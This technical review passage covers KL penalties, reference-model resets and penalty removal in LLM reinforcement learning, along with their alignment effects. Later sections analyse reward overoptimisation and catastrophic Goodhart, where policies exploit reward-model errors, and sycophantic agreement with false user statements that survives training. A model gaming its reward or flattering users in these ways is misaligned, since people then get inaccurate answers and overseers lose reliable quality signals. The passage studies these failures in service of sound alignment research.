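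## Moving the reference model or dropping the penalty

The results so far mostly assume a fixed reference model and a fixed β, but practitioners often change both. Some replace the reference model during training, while others weaken the penalty when the model is doing badly or remove it. These changes should let models discover more if the penalty was preventing them from reaching rare responses, but should make little difference if sampling was the obstacle.

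### What a reset does to the penalty

A reset makes the current policy the new reference model. Suppose that each round of training reaches the regularised optimum exactly and that a reset follows every round. With π_0 as the original reference model, the first round gives

π_1(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( r(y)/β )

The second round starts from π_1 and multiplies by the same factor again. After K rounds,

π_K(y) ∝ π_0(y) · exp( K · r(y)/β )

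This is the regularised optimum for the original reference model with β/K in place of β, so the reach bound loosens from exp(R/β) to exp(KR/β). Resets weaken the penalty, but if π_0(y) = 0, every later policy also gives y zero probability.

The table follows the one-in-a-billion geometry proof, with a reward of 1 against 0 for everything else and β = 0.4.

| Rounds | Equivalent β for a single round | Probability of the short proof |
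|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 12 in a billion |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.044 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

The final policy has a KL divergence of 20.4 from the original model, although the divergence between policies from consecutive rounds never exceeds 0.6. A low KL reading during a run that resets the reference model is therefore a poor measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

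If the reward estimate changes between rounds, the exponent after K rounds contains the sum of the estimates. The resulting policy is the same as one round would give with the average estimate and a penalty of β/K. Errors that vary from round to round partly cancel, but an error common to every round grows with K.

*Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) uses the same procedure, known as posterior policy iteration, to remove an unwanted KL penalty. The penalty is zero once the policy and its reference coincide. The agents in the paper explore small grid worlds, not language.

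Some preference experiments already include this effect. Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 when they compared SE-POPO with other methods, and they replaced the reference model after each of three rounds. With exact training, the last policy would have been the optimum for β = 0.033.

A slowly moving reference model does the same thing gradually. Suppose the reference's log-probabilities move a fraction τ of the way towards the policy's after each round. After K exact rounds, the policy is the optimum for a penalty coefficient of β / (1 + (K − 1)τ). With τ = 0.01, the coefficient halves after 101 rounds. Averaging the two networks' weights instead of their log-probabilities only approximates this.

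### Where real training departs from the formula

An exact round with β = 0.4 makes the short proof 12 times as likely even if nobody has ever sampled it, because the formula assumes the rewards are known. Suppose instead that each round draws 100,000 responses and that the reward model scores the unseen proof like any other response. If the first round misses the proof, its probability is still one in a billion at the reset. Resets can compound a gain only after something has raised that probability, so ten such rounds find the proof no more often than a million draws from the original model would.

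Training also usually stops before it reaches the optimum. If each round makes half of the change in log-probabilities needed to reach its optimum, K rounds are equivalent to a single round trained to the optimum with a KL coefficient of 2β/K.

Resets can make accidental losses permanent too. Take two correct proofs with the same reward, each with a probability of 50% under the original model. Exact training keeps them equally likely, but sampling noise can push one of them down to 1%. With a fixed reference model, the penalty for this imbalance is 0.64 · β, which pushes the proof's probability back towards 50%. After a reset, the new reference model also gives that proof a probability of 1%, so the penalty no longer pushes it back up.

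### Resets in a long training run

The best-known use of reference-model resets is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that ProRL's developers introduced them because training stalled after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated KL penalty began to dominate the objective.

NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such a run in detail. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already fine-tuned to reason at length, on about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, and used programs to check the answers. They used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because of this rescaling, the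 same β can be a stronger penalty on some prompts than on others.

The run had eight stages and took about 16,000 GPU hours. When scores on held-out tasks fell or stopped rising, the researchers reset the reference model and the optimiser state. When they extended the first stage without a reset as a test, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, validation scores continued to improve. Over the whole run, first-attempt scores rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets.

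These gains can't be attributed to resetting the reference model alone. Later stages also added new data, took more samples per prompt, penalised responses that never ended and allowed longer answers. No run reset the reference model while keeping everything else fixed, including the optimiser state.

The penalty was also tiny from the start, with β = 0.0001. Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to 1 would reduce the reward by only 0.002. The penalty can still matter late in training because reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and small changes to each one add up. A total divergence of 1,000 would reduce the reward by 0.1. In such a run, resetting the reference model mostly removes the penalty for accumulated changes in how the model writes, and has little effect on whether it can reach a rare answer.

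### Removing the penalty

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the KL term altogether and makes two other changes that affect exploration. GRPO limits how much one update can change a token's probability, typically by the same percentage in both directions. DAPO loosens only the upper limit, so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. It also discards prompts on which the sampled responses all succeed or all fail, since equal rewards within a group provide no training signal in GRPO.

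The limit on each update slows changes in a token's probability but doesn't cap the total change over many updates. NVIDIA's run used an upper limit of 40% per update. At that rate, a token with a probability of one in a billion could reach even odds in about 60 updates, but only if the model sampled it and earned a reward for it each time.

In NVIDIA's smaller tests, DAPO's clipping and filtering improved validation scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition by up to 5%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DAPO with plain GRPO. On Qwen2.5-7B, DAPO solved 31.4% of the training problems at the first attempt and GRPO solved 26.1%. On unseen problems from the same source, the scores were closer, at 26.5% and 25.1%, and DAPO needed three to six times as many samples per batch. Neither method used a KL term,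 so the comparison measures the effect of DAPO's other features and not the effect of dropping the penalty.

Direct tests of the penalty have given conflicting results. Yue and colleagues found that adding a KL term with β = 0.001 to GRPO left first-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. *Scaling Up RL* reports that GRPO without a penalty soon concentrated on a narrow set of outputs, and that a penalty with β = 0.0001 slowed this. The starting models may explain the difference. Yue and colleagues started from a base model without fine-tuning, while *Scaling Up RL* started from a model that already reasoned well and argues that the penalty is mainly useful in that case.

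### A penalty that follows accuracy

EXPO, a method from Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO*, weakens the penalty when the model is failing. The reasoning is that a reference model which can't solve the current problems is a poor guide. In each batch the penalty strength is

β · ( tanh(a) + 1 ) / 2

where a is the share of correct responses in the batch and β = 0.02. The strength is therefore 0.01 when every response is wrong and about 0.018 when every response is right. EXPO also changes which problems the model trains on, favouring those it solves about half the time.

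On Qwen3-8B-Base, the full method raised average pass@32 over six mathematics benchmarks from 74.0% with GRPO to 76.7%. The adaptive penalty alone reached 75.2%, and problem selection alone reached 76.3%. All of the penalty's net gain came from AIME 2025, where it solved three more of the 30 problems. Scores fell slightly on three of the other benchmarks and did not change on the remaining two.

The adaptive penalty is also always weaker than the GRPO baseline's fixed penalty of 0.02. Lin and colleagues did not test a constant penalty of about 0.014, which would show whether adjusting the penalty matters or only lowering its average.

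### A penalty on prompts instead of responses

A language model assigns a probability to the prompt as well as the response, even though it doesn't generate the prompt during training. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prompt's probability drifts far during GRPO training while the KL divergence on responses stays low. Their method, ERPO, removes the penalty on responses and penalises the drift on prompts instead. It also gives more weight to prompts that were likely under the original model. The new penalty doesn't act directly on responses, although the same network computes both probabilities.

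The ERPO experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,500 math problems for 240 steps, then averaged results over sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. Pass@32 over six benchmarks was 46.3% for the base model, 57.5% for GRPO with a response penalty of 0.01, and 61.1% for ERPO. Average accuracy was 27.4% with GRPO and 33.6% with ERPO.

In one test, GRPO's accuracy on held-out problems fell from about 75% to 58.4% at step 240, the step used for the main comparison. The baseline may therefore have been unusually weak at that step, and ERPO's advantage may come largely from stability. Removing both penalties made training fail to converge.

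For the question of discovery, the more useful result is that the responses moved little after Zhou and colleagues removed the penalty on them. The average KL measure on responses was 0.060 with the response penalty, and it rose only to 0.100 when they used the prompt penalty instead and left out the weighting. If the response penalty had been strongly constraining the policy, the measure would probably have risen much more.

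### Which limit should be tighter

Most evidence on whether models leave their reference model's range comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and usually awards 1 or 0. Unlike preference training, RLVR has no reward model to exploit, so dropping the penalty carries less risk of reward overoptimisation. It also gives all correct answers the same reward, however good they are. The third limit, the information in a comparison, does not apply because no one compares responses. But a group of wrong answers provides no reward signal, whereas in preference training a judge can still choose between two mediocre essays.

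The formula for the optimum gives a rough prediction of whether the penalty or sampling will be the tighter limit. As before, a response with a reward advantage of Δ stays below even odds at the optimum if its reference probability is less than about exp(−Δ/β). In N draws from the reference model, training will probably miss it if that probability is much less than 1/N. Sampling is therefore the tighter limit when

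N < exp(Δ/β), or equivalently β < Δ / log N

For Δ = 1, the two limits are equal at β = 0.36 with 16 draws per prompt, at 0.14 with a thousand draws, and at 0.07 with a million. The RLVR experiments described here use penalties of 0.02 or less, so the sampling limit should be far tighter. Experiments can test whether models get around it by generalising from one problem to another.

### Coverage after training without a penalty

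Yue and colleagues used pass@k, with k up to 1,024, to measure the range of problems that published RLVR models could solve. The models were based on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained counterpart at k = 128.

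Their own training runs are the cleanest test because the runs had no KL term. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, taking eight samples per prompt, and held out 821 problems from the same source for testing.

| Model | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
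| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Five other algorithms, also without a penalty, gave a test pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%.

Without a penalty, the best policy always answers correctly on any problem the base model has some chance of solving, so optimising the objective should have raised pass@256 on the training problems. The fall must instead come from how training approximates that optimum, since it samples only a few responses and updates for one problem affect others. The lower pass@128 in the run with β = 0.001 must also come from the training process, because exp(1/β) is so large that the optimum is practically the same.

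On AIME 2024, one published model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved 23, including all of those 19. In a range of about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23. Only one of the 20 was a problem the starting model had not solved.

A correct final answer can come from faulty reasoning, so the researchers also read solutions to the hardest AIME problems the models had solved. For the base model, they found at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge.

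They also argue that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base models, because the trained models' responses have as low a perplexity under the base model as its own responses do. This evidence is weaker. Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a response, so one new idea barely changes it. In a proof of 1,000 tokens, one step with a probability of one in a billion raises perplexity by only 2%, even if that step is what made the proof new. The test also used only two problems.

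### Problems gained and lost

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models problem by problem and with far more attempts. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL, whose developers argued that long training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, especially outside the areas where its base model is already strong. The comparison gave the ProRL models, which were trained with a KL penalty and resets, 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and 2,048 for most other tasks.

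The second ProRL checkpoint solved 48 problems that its base model had missed and missed 175 that its base model had solved, a net loss of 127 problems. Chance alone would produce some gains and some losses, but in roughly equal numbers.

However, the base model had already solved over 90% of the mathematics problems, so there was little left to gain. The results look more balanced when expressed as rates.

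| Checkpoint and domain | Gained, of those the base model missed | Lost, of those the base model solved |
|---|---|---|
| First, mathematics | 5 of 136 (3.7%) | 56 of 1,411 (4.0%) |
| First, other tasks | 31 of 705 (4.4%) | 107 of 1,152 (9.3%) |
| Second, mathematics | 9 of 136 (6.6%) | 62 of 1,411 (4.4%) |
| Second, other tasks | 39 of 705 (5.5%) | 113 of 1,152 (9.8%) |

In a separate set of puzzles, ProRL still led the base model at the largest number of attempts on three tasks, including one type of graph colouring. On another task, counting the legs in a group of animals, ProRL's success rate with one attempt was 28% and the base model's was 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL's was 30% and the base model's was 40%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gains come from combining skills the base model already had, or from putting answers in the format the checker requires.

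They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, by DAPO and by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. The results below compare both trained models with the base model at 256 attempts per problem, on the two benchmarks where scores changed most.

| Benchmark | DAPO, gained | DAPO, lost | Fine-tuning, gained | Fine-tuning, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 12 | 34 | 28 | 18 |
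| OlympiadBench | 25 | 61 | 49 | 25 |

Fine-tuning matched or improved the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. Both methods trained the same network, so it was capable of learning to solve more problems than it did under DAPO. Fine-tuning supplied solutions that the model would otherwise have had to find for itself. Yue and colleagues report a similar contrast, in which a model trained on reasoning from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

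Removing the penalty left coverage flat or lower, while supplying solutions from elsewhere raised it. This supports the view that sampling limits discovery more than the penalty does. Qu and colleagues' experiments with hints, also run without a penalty, support this view too.

### Evidence that training extends the range

Several papers from 2026 dispute the claim that RLVR can't take a model beyond its base model. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks the problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable fraction of them became solvable during standard training, both on familiar kinds of problem and on a held-out benchmark. But the model also stopped solving some problems that the base model could solve, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains as training continued. On this account, pass@256 can stay flat or fall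 even when the model has learned to solve new problems. Restricting updates to the hardest group of training problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

Some of these problems would look newly solvable even without training, because a model can fail 256 times on a problem it occasionally solves. A fair count requires sampling the base model again as well.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a mechanism in which small improvements to each step of reasoning multiply, because the chance of completing a long chain is the product of the chances of its steps. In the 30-step version of the geometry proof, if practice on easier problems raises the chance of each step from 50% to 90%, the chance of the whole proof rises from about one in a billion to 4%. The model would then probably find the proof within a few dozen attempts, without ever having sampled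 it during training.

In this example the penalty could become the tighter limit. The proof is now 45 million times as likely as before. With a reward range of 1, the reach bound allows an increase of that size only if β is below about 0.057. A run with β = 0.02 or less could achieve this increase, but a preference-training run with β = 0.1 could not.

The mechanism, like step-by-step search, doesn't help with a proof that depends on a single new idea. This fits the view in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) that training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its ability.

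Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report the largest gains. In each of three rounds, they find the problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then continue training with GRPO. Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5.

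The gain depends on solutions from outside, so it is consistent with a limit on sampling. It may also be smaller than it looks, because some of the base scores are surprisingly low. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, although Wu and colleagues measured 83.3% for an older DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. Something in the set-up, such as a limit on length, probably lowered the base models' scores, and a few example solutions might be enough to teach a model to work within that constraint.

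The same concern applies to EXPO's results. Ordinary GRPO with a penalty of 0.02 raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average pass@32 from 61.6% to 70.0%, but responses were limited to 3,072 tokens. Wu and colleagues found that, before training, this model wrote 10,422 tokens on average on mathematics benchmarks with a much higher limit. Much of the apparent gain in the range of problems it can solve could come from learning to finish within the 3,072-token limit.

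Studies of the models' internal workings haven't settled the dispute. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that have no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as new reasoning behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which outputs a model produces but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. A new feature could also help a model use old skills more reliably, so neither result shows whether the model has reached answers it could not have sampled before.

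### What carries over to preference training

When the penalty is small and answers can be checked, the evidence suggests that sampling limits exploration more than the penalty does. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters. The runs without a penalty also had other limits, including a few hundred training steps and eight or 16 samples per prompt. More samples seem to help. Yue and colleagues found that going from eight to 32 samples per prompt slightly improved pass@k at large k, but the trained model still didn't overtake the base model.

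Preference training often uses a stronger penalty, with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and many of the differences it rewards are small. With β = 0.1 and a reward advantage of 1.1, about the typical gap in Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulated judgements, a run would need some 60,000 draws per prompt before the penalty limited it more than sampling did. With an advantage of 0.3, it would need only 20. A response that the reference model gives 4% of the time has about an even chance of appearing among 16 samples, but if every other response is worse by 0.3, the optimal policy gives it less than half the time. Weakening the penalty or resetting the reference model can therefore change the outcome considerably when the better response is fairly common and the improvement is modest, but training must first find rare and much better responses by sampling.

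## What the limit costs and protects in alignment

A KL penalty preserves the reference model's flaws in the trained model. It also keeps down the probability of every response that is rare under the reference model, whether that response is a better proof or nonsense that the reward model scores too highly. A strong penalty therefore helps alignment when the reward model is less reliable than the reference model, and harms it when the reverse is true.

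### Faults that survive training

Suppose a user states something false. The reference model agrees 99% of the time and corrects the user 1% of the time. At the regularised optimum, the two behaviours become equally common when the correction's reward advantage is

β · log( 0.99 / 0.01 ) = 4.6 · β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, the optimal policy makes two responses equally likely when their reward gap equals β times the logarithm of their probability ratio under the reference model. At β = 0.1, the correction needs a reward advantage of 0.46 to be as likely as agreement, which under the Bradley–Terry model means judges prefer it 61% of the time. The table shows how often the optimal policy still agrees with the false statement.

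| Judges prefer the correction | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 55% | 93% | 64% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 63% | 3% | Almost never |
| 70% | 2% | Almost never | Almost never |

Weakening the KL penalty removes a fault in the model's behaviour if judges notice it even slightly. If they don't notice it, the faulty and fault-free behaviours earn equal rewards, so their relative odds stay the same as in the original reference model at every penalty strength β. Resetting the reference model doesn't help either, because each round preserves those odds.

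A reference model can also be confidently wrong where it has little data. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots with a penalty towards a reference policy fitted to expert demonstrations. In each state, this policy is a normal distribution over actions with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Away from the demonstrations, σ₀ shrank towards zero even where the mean was a poor choice. The penalty's gradient contains the term (a − μ₀)/σ₀², where a is the robot's action. For an action 0.1 away from the mean, reducing σ₀ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises this term from 10 to 100,000.

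Rudner and colleagues prove that the gradient grows without limit as σ₀ approaches zero, and in their experiments training became slow and unstable. Setting a minimum for σ₀ would prevent this but would still pull the robot towards poor actions. They instead used a reference policy that becomes less certain away from the demonstrations.

Language models choose among separate tokens, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly, but overconfidence still makes faults harder to correct. If the reference model agreed with the false statement 99.9999% of the time, the correction would need an advantage of 13.8 · β to become as likely as agreement, three times the earlier figure.

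### When minority preferences disappear

Some questions have no single best answer. If 70% of people prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea, we might want the model to suggest tea 30% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) takes this matching as the goal. Matching requires each response's probability to be proportional to exp(r). The regularised optimum has this form when β = 1 and the reference model gives every response equal probability.

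With β = 1 and a reference model that suggests tea 10% of the time, the optimal policy suggests it only 4.5% of the time, even though the reward model is perfect. If the reference model almost never suggests tea, the trained model almost never does either. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse. They also show that replacing KL with another f-divergence, such as chi-squared, doesn't remove the bias. The optimum still depends on the reference model's probabilities, so two responses with equal rewards don't become equally likely.

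At the penalties used in practice, however, the reference model is only part of the cause. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that suggests both drinks equally often, the optimal policy suggests tea only 0.02% of the time, because the small β magnifies the majority's preference. Xiao and colleagues also point out that, without regularisation, a model would always give the answer that 51% of people prefer. With β = 0.1 and an unbiased reference model, it would give that answer 60% of the time. The penalty thus passes on the reference model's bias but also limits how much training magnifies the majority's preference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL term only counteracts.

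In experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt. The reference model usually gave one response nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. The researchers suggest that differences in length may be the cause. A large gap in probability between two responses doesn't necessarily show that the model strongly favours the opinion in one of them.

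Their alternative method rewards randomness among responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, and keeps the KL penalty for the rest. With β = 1, it reduced the average divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Matching the distribution of preferences suits questions of taste better than questions of fact, because a wrong answer that appeals to 30% of judges shouldn't appear 30% of the time.

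### Diversity at the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether the regularised optimum gives every high-reward response a high probability. They identify two common settings in which it doesn't.

When the KL penalty is weak, small differences in reward produce enormous differences in probability. With β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally common in the reference model. Most training on mathematics rewards all correct answers equally, which preserves the reference model's odds between them, so a correct method that was 1,000 times rarer than another remains 1,000 times rarer.

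*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every response keeps a nonzero probability if the reference model gives it one. The suggestion of tea, at 0.02%, meets that definition, but few users would ever see it.

In a test by GX-Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B earned a reward of 1 for writing either "1" or "2" in the right format. With the ordinary KL penalty at various strengths, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the base model favoured. Equal rewards alone would have preserved the base model's odds between the two answers, so unless those odds were already extreme, sampling noise during training must have contributed.

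Their remedy, called MARA, changes the rewards. Among the good responses in a batch, it finds the one most likely under the reference model, z, and gives every other good response y the reward

r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

The extra reward exactly offsets the rarity of y, so all good responses are equally likely at the optimum. Many MARA runs produced "1" and "2" about equally often. In a creative task, Qwen3-1.7B trained with MARA scored 1.45 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.28 for the same algorithm without MARA. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.9 to 4.1, but a measure of semantic diversity fell slightly.

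MARA can increase the share of a rare good response only after training has sampled it. It also partly weakens the KL penalty's protection against reward model errors. If the reward model mistakenly scores a nonsense string above the threshold for good responses, MARA offsets that string's low probability under the reference model too, making it as likely as the good responses.

### Overoptimisation and the size of the KL budget

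In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising an imperfect reward model affects quality. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead and trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels. They then optimised responses for the proxy and tracked the responses' gold scores. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then stalled or fell while the proxy score kept improving.

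According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model, degrade similarly at high divergence, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data.

How well the penalty protects against the reward model's errors depends on how large they are and how rare the wrongly rewarded responses are under the reference model. Suppose the reward model correctly gives the one-in-a-billion geometry proof a reward of 1 and ordinary responses 0. If it mistakenly gives 1 to the nonsense string, which has a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the proof remains a million times as likely as the string at every β. But if it gives the string a reward of 2, the string overtakes the proof once β falls below 0.072. The optimum then never gives the proof more than 2% probability at any β, because a strong penalty keeps both responses rare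 and a weak one favours the string.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) provides evidence that staying close to a reference model helps prevent overoptimisation in a way that randomness alone does not. It compares the KL penalty with a bonus for random output that uses no reference model. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, training with the bonus soon overoptimised unless the learning rate was 10⁻⁷ or lower, while training with the KL penalty was stable at ten times that rate. Strict limits on the size of each update didn't prevent overoptimisation in the runs without a reference model.

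How far a policy can safely move also depends on how much data trained the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simple model in which responses have independent, normally distributed rewards. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

√( min( log M, K ) )

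The budget should therefore grow like log M. A larger one adds nothing to the achievable gain and risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

The researchers tested how peak gold reward depends on M, the number of training comparisons, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and used the proxy to select among them. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while one based on √M explained 80.3%. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence that growth is very slow than that it follows √(log M) exactly. If the achievable gain does grow as √(log M), the 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only about 40%.

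For the one-in-a-billion proof, the policy needs a KL budget of 20.7. log M reaches that value at about a billion comparisons, which is roughly the number of draws needed to find the proof by sampling. The two numbers are similar because the theory treats all rewards as independent, so a comparison provides no information about responses it doesn't include. A reward model that generalises could justify a larger budget with less data.

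The experiment selected or reweighted samples from the original model instead of training a policy. Choosing the best of 8,192 samples corresponds to a divergence of only about 8. All the comparisons came from a fixed dataset, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and data collected during training to future work.

### Reward errors that defeat the penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the reward model's largest errors affect this protection. It treats the measured reward as true quality plus an error. The errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential function as that size grows.

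Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average measured reward by at least about 10. Its KL divergence is only 0.15, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.015. A policy that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses achieves the same increase with a divergence of 0.0003, and true quality hardly changes in either case.

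Kwa and colleagues prove that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, is then infinite at every β, so the regularised objective has no optimum.

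With light tails, by contrast, a small divergence allows only a small increase in reward. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), raising the chance of an error above 1,000 to 1% would give a divergence of about 9.9 instead of 0.15. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average quality rises without limit as β approaches zero.

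These theorems don't establish what would happen in a real training run. The heavy-tailed result proves that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training finds them. Clipping the reward to a fixed range rules out such policies. The light-tailed result assumes independent errors, which the researchers consider unrealistic. For example, a judge who likes long answers makes errors that depend on the response's other qualities.

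Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. On 16,000 responses from Llama-2-7B-chat, the scores of the Starling 7B reward model looked approximately normal. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. These results are reassuring about these models, but a training run can spend much longer searching for errors than the eight hours of computing used here.

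### A tighter penalty, and what online judgements add

Even when rewards are bounded, the KL penalty can let the policy move too far from the reference model. With β = 0.04 and R = 1, the reach bound is 72 billion. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds the tighter chi-squared penalty, which lowers the bound to the order of 1 + R/β, or about 26.

They study offline training and prove that their method, χPO, can compete with any policy that the data cover well. For a comparison policy π′ and n labelled pairs, its shortfall in plain reward is at most of the order of

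V_max · exp(2R) · √( C · log|Π| / n )

if β has a suitable value. Here V_max limits the range of the implied rewards, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and C is the average of π′(y)/π_ref(y) over the responses of π′. DPO, by contrast, needs good coverage of every policy in the class.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. In a version with n = 1,000, the reference model gives a safe response half the time, two rare responses one time in 2,000 each, and a worthless response otherwise. The safe response earns a reward of ½. The learner knows that one rare response earns 1 and the other 0, but not which. There is a 14% chance that neither appears in the 1,000 comparisons, leaving the learner to guess.

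| Policy after training, β = 0.05 | Rare response that the learner guesses is good | Safe response | Average reward if the guess is wrong | Average reward if the guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 96% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| KL plus chi-squared | 0.5% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If both guesses are equally likely to be right, the average reward is about 0.5 under either penalty. The chi-squared policy gets this reward reliably because it almost never gives a response the data don't cover, including the best one, while the KL policy either discovers the best response or exploits a mistake.

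Online training changes this trade-off because the guess can be tested. If the learner guesses wrong under the KL penalty, its policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time in the next round. When the reference model supplies the second response in each pair, about half of the pairs compare the worthless response with the safe one, and judges prefer the safe one 62% of the time. Fewer than a hundred pairs are usually enough to reveal the mistake. The learner then switches to the other rare response, which is the best one.

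The wrong guess works much like an exploration bonus here. Under the chi-squared penalty, the policy would write the worthless rare response only about once in 190 attempts, so correcting the mistake would take thousands of pairs. Tight control makes a policy safer to use with its current reward model but leaves fewer opportunities to improve that model. Huang and colleagues note that online feedback reduces overoptimisation, though collecting it is often too expensive.

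This works only if judges recognise the worthless response. If they share the learner's mistake, more comparisons make the learner more confident in it.

### When the judge is also a model

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied online DPO with language models as judges of creative writing. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the preferred one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used its labels to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and used the smaller judges' preferences to train policies of up to 8 billion parameters.

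Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories. Yet policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched settings, by 126 Elo points on average. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about two-thirds of comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause.

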